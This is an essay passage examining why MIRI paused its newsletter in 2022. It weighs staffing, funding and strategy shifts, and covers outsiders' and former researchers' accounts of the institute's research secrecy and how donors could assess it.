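None of these statements explains the newsletter's pause. Neither Stewart's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) nor MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives a reason for it. MIRI's staff answered many questions under the January update on LessWrong and the EA Forum, but did not explain the pause. The closest they came was an exchange about honesty on the EA Forum, in which MIRI defended its record of candour but granted that the "Death with Dignity" post had been "needlessly confusing".

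Of the explanations MIRI's own writing suggests, a shortage of staff is the most plausible. Mitchell Howe writes in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* that Bensinger had largely done MIRI's communications work alone since 2014. At the start of 2024 the team consisted of Bensinger and Duleba. Stewart joined in February and revived the newsletter in April. Duleba said staffing was the main constraint on her plans, and that it was hard to find people who wrote very well, argued carefully and shared MIRI's outlook.

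Staffing explains the newsletter's return better than its pause. Bensinger had produced it without a team for years, through 2021, so a lack of staff can't by itself have stopped it in 2022. But a newsletter that depends on one person can stop when that person has more urgent work. In 2022 MIRI was publishing long essays and debates, and by early 2023 it had more interview requests than it could meet. Howe doesn't say whether such work took Bensinger away from the newsletter.

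Howe describes how slowly MIRI produced public writing even with more people. Its staff disagreed about what would persuade different audiences, and they had many false starts in trying to make precise arguments easy to read. Some were disappointed by how little they had published in 2024. In a reply to Roko (2024) on the EA Forum, a member of the communications team also attributed much of that year's quiet to the work of changing strategy. Howe promised that in 2025 the team would publish on time even when it wasn't fully satisfied with the wording.

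### Money and donors

In December 2024 MIRI (2024) explained why it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019. It had received major support in 2020 and 2021, and had needed less money while it scaled back its alignment research and reconsidered its strategy. Two large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021 had greatly increased its reserves, which stood at about $20 million in October 2023, according to a staff reply to a donor. Between 2019 and 2023, its annual spending ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020.

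MIRI had planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024 but cancelled it because it expected to finish the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had spent less than planned, and its investments had done well. This is consistent with Bourgon's 2020 statement that MIRI would appeal to donors once it had a firm plan, though by the time it had one, it didn't urgently need their money.

So for several years MIRI could tell small donors very little without running short of money. It spent the least in 2022, the year the newsletter stopped. MIRI didn't need the newsletter to pay its bills, though that doesn't show that it stopped the newsletter because it had enough money. In 2024, MIRI admitted that it no longer knew how many of its old funders would support the new work. When it held a fundraiser a year later, with a target of $6 million, it raised just over $1.8 million and secured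 all the matching funds on offer.

During that fundraiser, an EA Forum reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets, and suggested that MIRI had withheld most of its work because it feared the information was dangerous. Duncan Sabien, of MIRI's communications team, replied under the MIRI post, agreeing that MIRI had made its research closed by default for that reason, "but that's not why" it didn't publish complete lists. Sabien said that MIRI wanted to be free to try many unusual things without justifying each one, that it looked for donors who were happy with that, and that those who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give it less.

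Sabien was speaking as an individual employee and was explaining MIRI's habits in 2025, not the pause of 2022. Asked about past projects, Sabien also mentioned a "research push of 2020/2021". Sabien said this ambitious effort by many people had been the right bet but had led to "(essentially) nothing". It may have been the last phase of the research that began in 2017, or a later attempt that MIRI has not described in public.

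## What did outsiders conclude from the silence, and were they right?

In 2018, when the newsletter was still arriving every month, outsiders began to complain about MIRI's silence on its research. They were right that they couldn't judge most of it. Some later concluded that MIRI had dropped its older research or was doing very little, and they were mostly wrong.

### Could anyone assess MIRI?

The most careful outside assessments came from Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the EA Forum who reviewed AI safety organisations every year to help donors choose between them. Larks read each organisation's publications and compared them with its budget. This method stopped working for MIRI in December 2018, a month after MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy, because Larks found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year, apart from a few pieces such as *Embedded Agency*.

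Larks saw the case for secrecy and didn't want researchers to reveal something dangerous to win a grant. But the researchers might also have been silent because they had failed to produce anything worth publishing, or because they enjoyed believing that they had exciting secrets. If donors give to anyone who asks for trust, they will attract charlatans, but if they refuse, they will push honest researchers to say too much. Larks suggested that large donors could read the private work and vouch for it to small ones, but saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this.

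Larks repeated the complaint a year later, and several LessWrong readers replied. One didn't expect MIRI to abuse its privacy, and pointed out that few people had checked its work closely even when it was public. But this reader relied on MIRI's annual reports and said that without them there would be a large risk of being "unpleasantly blindsided" by news that the research had been doomed for years. Something close to that happened in December 2020, when MIRI announced that its main private project had largely failed. Larks had given little weight to MIRI's 2019 admission that progress was slow, because organisations differ so much in how favourably they describe themselves.

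A researcher whose work MIRI funded suggested, more practically, that donors could judge MIRI by its public output alone and treat the private research as a cost, like a charity's overheads. Larks ended up doing roughly this. In the review of 2021, Larks wrote that the failure of the private programme made no great difference, because Larks had never given it much credit. Larks praised Garrabrant's public work on finite factored sets and could still report MIRI's finances, including about $30 million in cash and pledges. So a patient donor could assess MIRI, but only by assuming that most of its research was worth very little.

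Outsiders also applied the word "secretive" to MIRI as a whole. In May 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For May*, called it a "local secretive AI alignment research group" and reported that it was leaving the Bay Area for a small town. He knew about the move because MIRI had just asked the public for advice on it, at length. The label was fair for MIRI's research but not for its handling of the move. His report turned out to be wrong when MIRI decided in June to stay.

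### What former researchers said

Two people who had worked at MIRI described its secrecy. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI "became very secretive about research" as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops with MIRI.) MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, since someone on a secret project might then have to admit that it existed. They were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

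Taylor left more than a year before MIRI announced its policy, so the announcement seems to have formalized and extended a practice that had already begun. MIRI sent its newsletter regularly throughout this time, which is further evidence that keeping research private didn't require MIRI to stop sending it.

She also described pressure to keep quiet about more than research results. People discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive, saying that serious discussion of the question would bring it closer. Executives made it clear socially that she shouldn't reveal things that would harm the "brand" of MIRI or CFAR. Her account is the best evidence that MIRI's caution once extended to talking about itself. It is one person's memory of events four years earlier, though a commenter from MIRI who had some criticisms of her post thought she was truthfully reporting what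 she recalled. MIRI had dropped any rule against discussing AGI forecasts by the end of 2021, when it published long debates on the subject.

Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, while the newsletter was on hiatus. He described that year in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a dialogue by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon. He was on a small team that Soares advised for about one week in six. The team started by studying Soares's "sharp left turn" and ended up looking for basic insights into how an idealised agent pursues its goals. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas even from the team, because he thought they were too close to insights that could make AI more powerful.

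The team could decide for themselves whether to share their own ideas, but as Kwa understood it, they needed Soares's approval to share his. The purpose of the project was to learn to think as Soares did, so in practice they could hardly tell their ideas from his. Before telling an outsider anything, they would have had to work out which of their ideas came from which of his. Kwa said this discouraged them from sharing anything at all.

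The fear was that Soares's way of thinking would spread from the team to other safety researchers, and from them to OpenAI, where it would speed up progress. In the comments, Kwa later gave a rough estimate of 15% for the chance that the way of thinking was useful enough to matter. If it was, he put the chance of it spreading at 15% if the team was careful and 50% if they talked to many people without publishing. With these estimates, care reduces the overall risk from 7.5% to about 2%, or by about five percentage points. He had once put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would make the reduction almost sixteen points, from 22.5% to about 7%.

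Kwa concluded that his team had been "overly cautious with infosec", which had delayed useful criticism. When they finally talked to an outside researcher, the researcher raised enough problems with their work that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa thought the team could have worked openly until they began to get impressive results, and only then gone private.

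Not all of Kwa's colleagues agreed with him. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team later, found the rules "basically reasonable" and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life, although he too thought the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Soares wrote that his agreement was with Vivek Hebbar, who led the work, and that the others were bound by Hebbar's judgement about confidentiality, not his own. Soares had tried to tell the team this several times. Kwa then softened his account and said that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases. So some of the secrecy came from junior researchers applying a stricter rule than Soares had set.

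This secrecy did not cover MIRI's news. MIRI could have told subscribers that the team existed, who was on it and roughly what it was studying without revealing any results.

### Had MIRI abandoned its older research?

After MIRI's December 2020 strategy update, one forum reader wrote that MIRI was giving up on its current approach to agent foundations. Another reader disagreed, having understood from the same update that MIRI was dropping a secret project and continuing with agent foundations.

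The first reader defended the claim by quoting MIRI, which had said that it was regrouping, that it might take on more varied projects, and that it might "commit to an entirely new approach". This sounded to the reader as if most of MIRI's effort would go into something new, and little into research like its work before 2017.

A MIRI employee then explained that MIRI was scaling back only the directions it had begun in 2017, and was still pursuing agent foundations and embedded agency. The reader accepted this, and it turned out that the two had partly meant different things by "agent foundations". The reader had meant any attempt to understand the basis of agency, which could include the failed project. The employee meant the specific problems in MIRI's original agenda, such as decision theory and reasoning about unproved mathematical statements, and the closely related problems of embedded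 agency.

The employee was right about the research, as Garrabrant's finite factored sets showed the next year. But the reader's mistake was easy to make. Larks made a similar one on 25 December 2020, in a hurried note that described the failed programme as work on "fundamental agent foundation 'deconfusion'". MIRI had never described the private project in any detail, so people probably assumed it was the MIRI research they already knew. In this case, secrecy about results made MIRI's strategy harder to understand, even though MIRI had published the strategy and was willing to answer questions about it.

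The reader's conclusion also became more accurate over time. In 2022 an employee told another questioner that Garrabrant, Demski and others were still working on these problems, but that MIRI as a whole had "diversified away" from the original agenda years earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer spending time on any of MIRI's current research projects.

### Was MIRI doing very little?

In December 2024 Roko, a longtime LessWrong user, asked what MIRI had been doing for the past twelve months. Roko cited a tax filing that showed MIRI had 11 people on its payroll at the end of 2022 and about $20 million in assets. Roko also cited MIRI's website, which listed a workshop from 2018, some papers from 2015 and a few from 2020 and 2021. Roko added that this was "not intended to be a hostile question", but a reader could easily infer from these facts that MIRI had a lot of money and almost no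 output.

Stewart replied for MIRI's communications team that MIRI was still doing some alignment research alongside its technical governance work, though much less than before. The communications team divided its work into "rock content" and "wave content" and was putting more effort into rock content, which meant large projects that it would announce later. It did some work in Washington, within the limits that US law sets for charities. Stewart attributed the rest of the silence largely to the work of changing strategy.

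His answer holds up fairly well. Other commenters linked to the governance team's research and pointed out that MIRI had sent formal comments to regulators drafting rules. One had heard that MIRI might be working on a book, and Yudkowsky and Soares did publish one in September 2025. MIRI was keeping quiet about some of its work in 2024, but only as authors normally do before a book is ready.

Roko's evidence was also out of date. The payroll figure was two years old and came from the middle of the hiatus, before MIRI built either of its new teams. When Roko asked, the newsletter had been back for eight months and had introduced the new staff as they arrived. So the question isn't evidence of what people concluded from the newsletter's absence, but it does show that someone interested enough to look up MIRI's tax filing could miss the newsletter's return.

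MIRI was partly to blame for that. One commenter searched its main website for links to the governance team's site and found them only in the two latest blog posts, which seemed odd for an institute that had made policy a priority. Around the same time, another MIRI employee admitted that a page on the website was out of date and pointed a prospective donor to the newsletters to learn about recent hires.

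### Explanations MIRI has not given

At least three ordinary explanations for the pause fit the dates. MIRI is not known to have given any of them, so what follows is inference.

The newsletter may have depended too much on one person at a time, first Bensinger and then Stewart, who revived it and posted the next issue, *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), to LessWrong. Being too busy would not easily explain why Bensinger managed the newsletter in 2021 but not in late 2022, when MIRI was publishing little on its blog. He may also have tired of the job, or thought a monthly digest was no longer worth the trouble.

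MIRI also had no fundraiser to prepare for, and by Larks's rough calculation in December 2021 it had enough money for about five years. But the newsletter had continued for more than a year after MIRI cancelled its 2020 fundraiser, so the lack of a fundraiser can't have stopped it on its own. More likely, it meant nobody had a strong reason to object when the newsletter began to fall behind schedule.

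The third possibility is that MIRI's writing had moved to LessWrong and the EA Forum, where its most engaged readers already were. When MIRI released an old draft there in 2022, an employee told readers that MIRI was making "a push to share a lot of our models" and that they should expect more posts soon. The employee explained that MIRI had become less sure how to help and thought the world's chances would improve if more people discussed the problem candidly. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to write because they were no longer focused on research. All this is strong evidence that MIRI had not decided to say less in 2022. It is weaker evidence about the newsletter, because a digest is more useful when the writing it covers is spread across several sites.

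These three explanations work best together. A busy writer could more easily let the newsletter lapse when MIRI didn't need donations and the people he most wanted to reach had already read the essays. The dependence on one writer seems the most important, because only that also explains why the newsletter returned when it did.

### What the silence cost donors and recruits

MIRI conceded in 2018 that private research would give donors less information and make it harder to attract staff. The missing newsletters made both problems worse. For twenty months, donors who didn't read the forums received no regular account of who had joined or left, what projects MIRI had started or how it was spending its money. Possible recruits also had less information. Kwa advised anyone in a position like his to start with a better understanding of Soares's views and weaknesses than he had.

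MIRI's best defence is that it had little to report. It had lost confidence in its main research and hadn't found a replacement, and reporting in every monthly newsletter that it was still looking would have been tedious. MIRI might also have misled people by describing plans that it dropped a few weeks later.

This defence is reasonable for a full strategy update but much weaker for the newsletter. In 2022 an employee explained in a comment how MIRI was choosing what to support while it had no plan of its own. MIRI would make sure that someone funded any idea that had "even a tiny scrap of hope" and lacked money, and it would put everything it had into an idea that showed significant hope, though none had yet. According to another comment, MIRI mainly wanted people who could come up with promising new ideas, and executives who could run large alignment projects mostly on their own. Donors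 and recruits needed this sort of information, and MIRI could have sent it to subscribers in two paragraphs.

But more news would not have solved the whole problem. By the time of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, the newsletter was running again and most of MIRI's work was meant for the public. Even so, an employee conceded in a comment under the fundraiser post that outsiders still had little to help them evaluate its future projects. MIRI intended to try things it had never done before, so its past work was a poor guide. The employee suggested that donors look at how the book and its publicity had gone, since those had also been new to MIRI.
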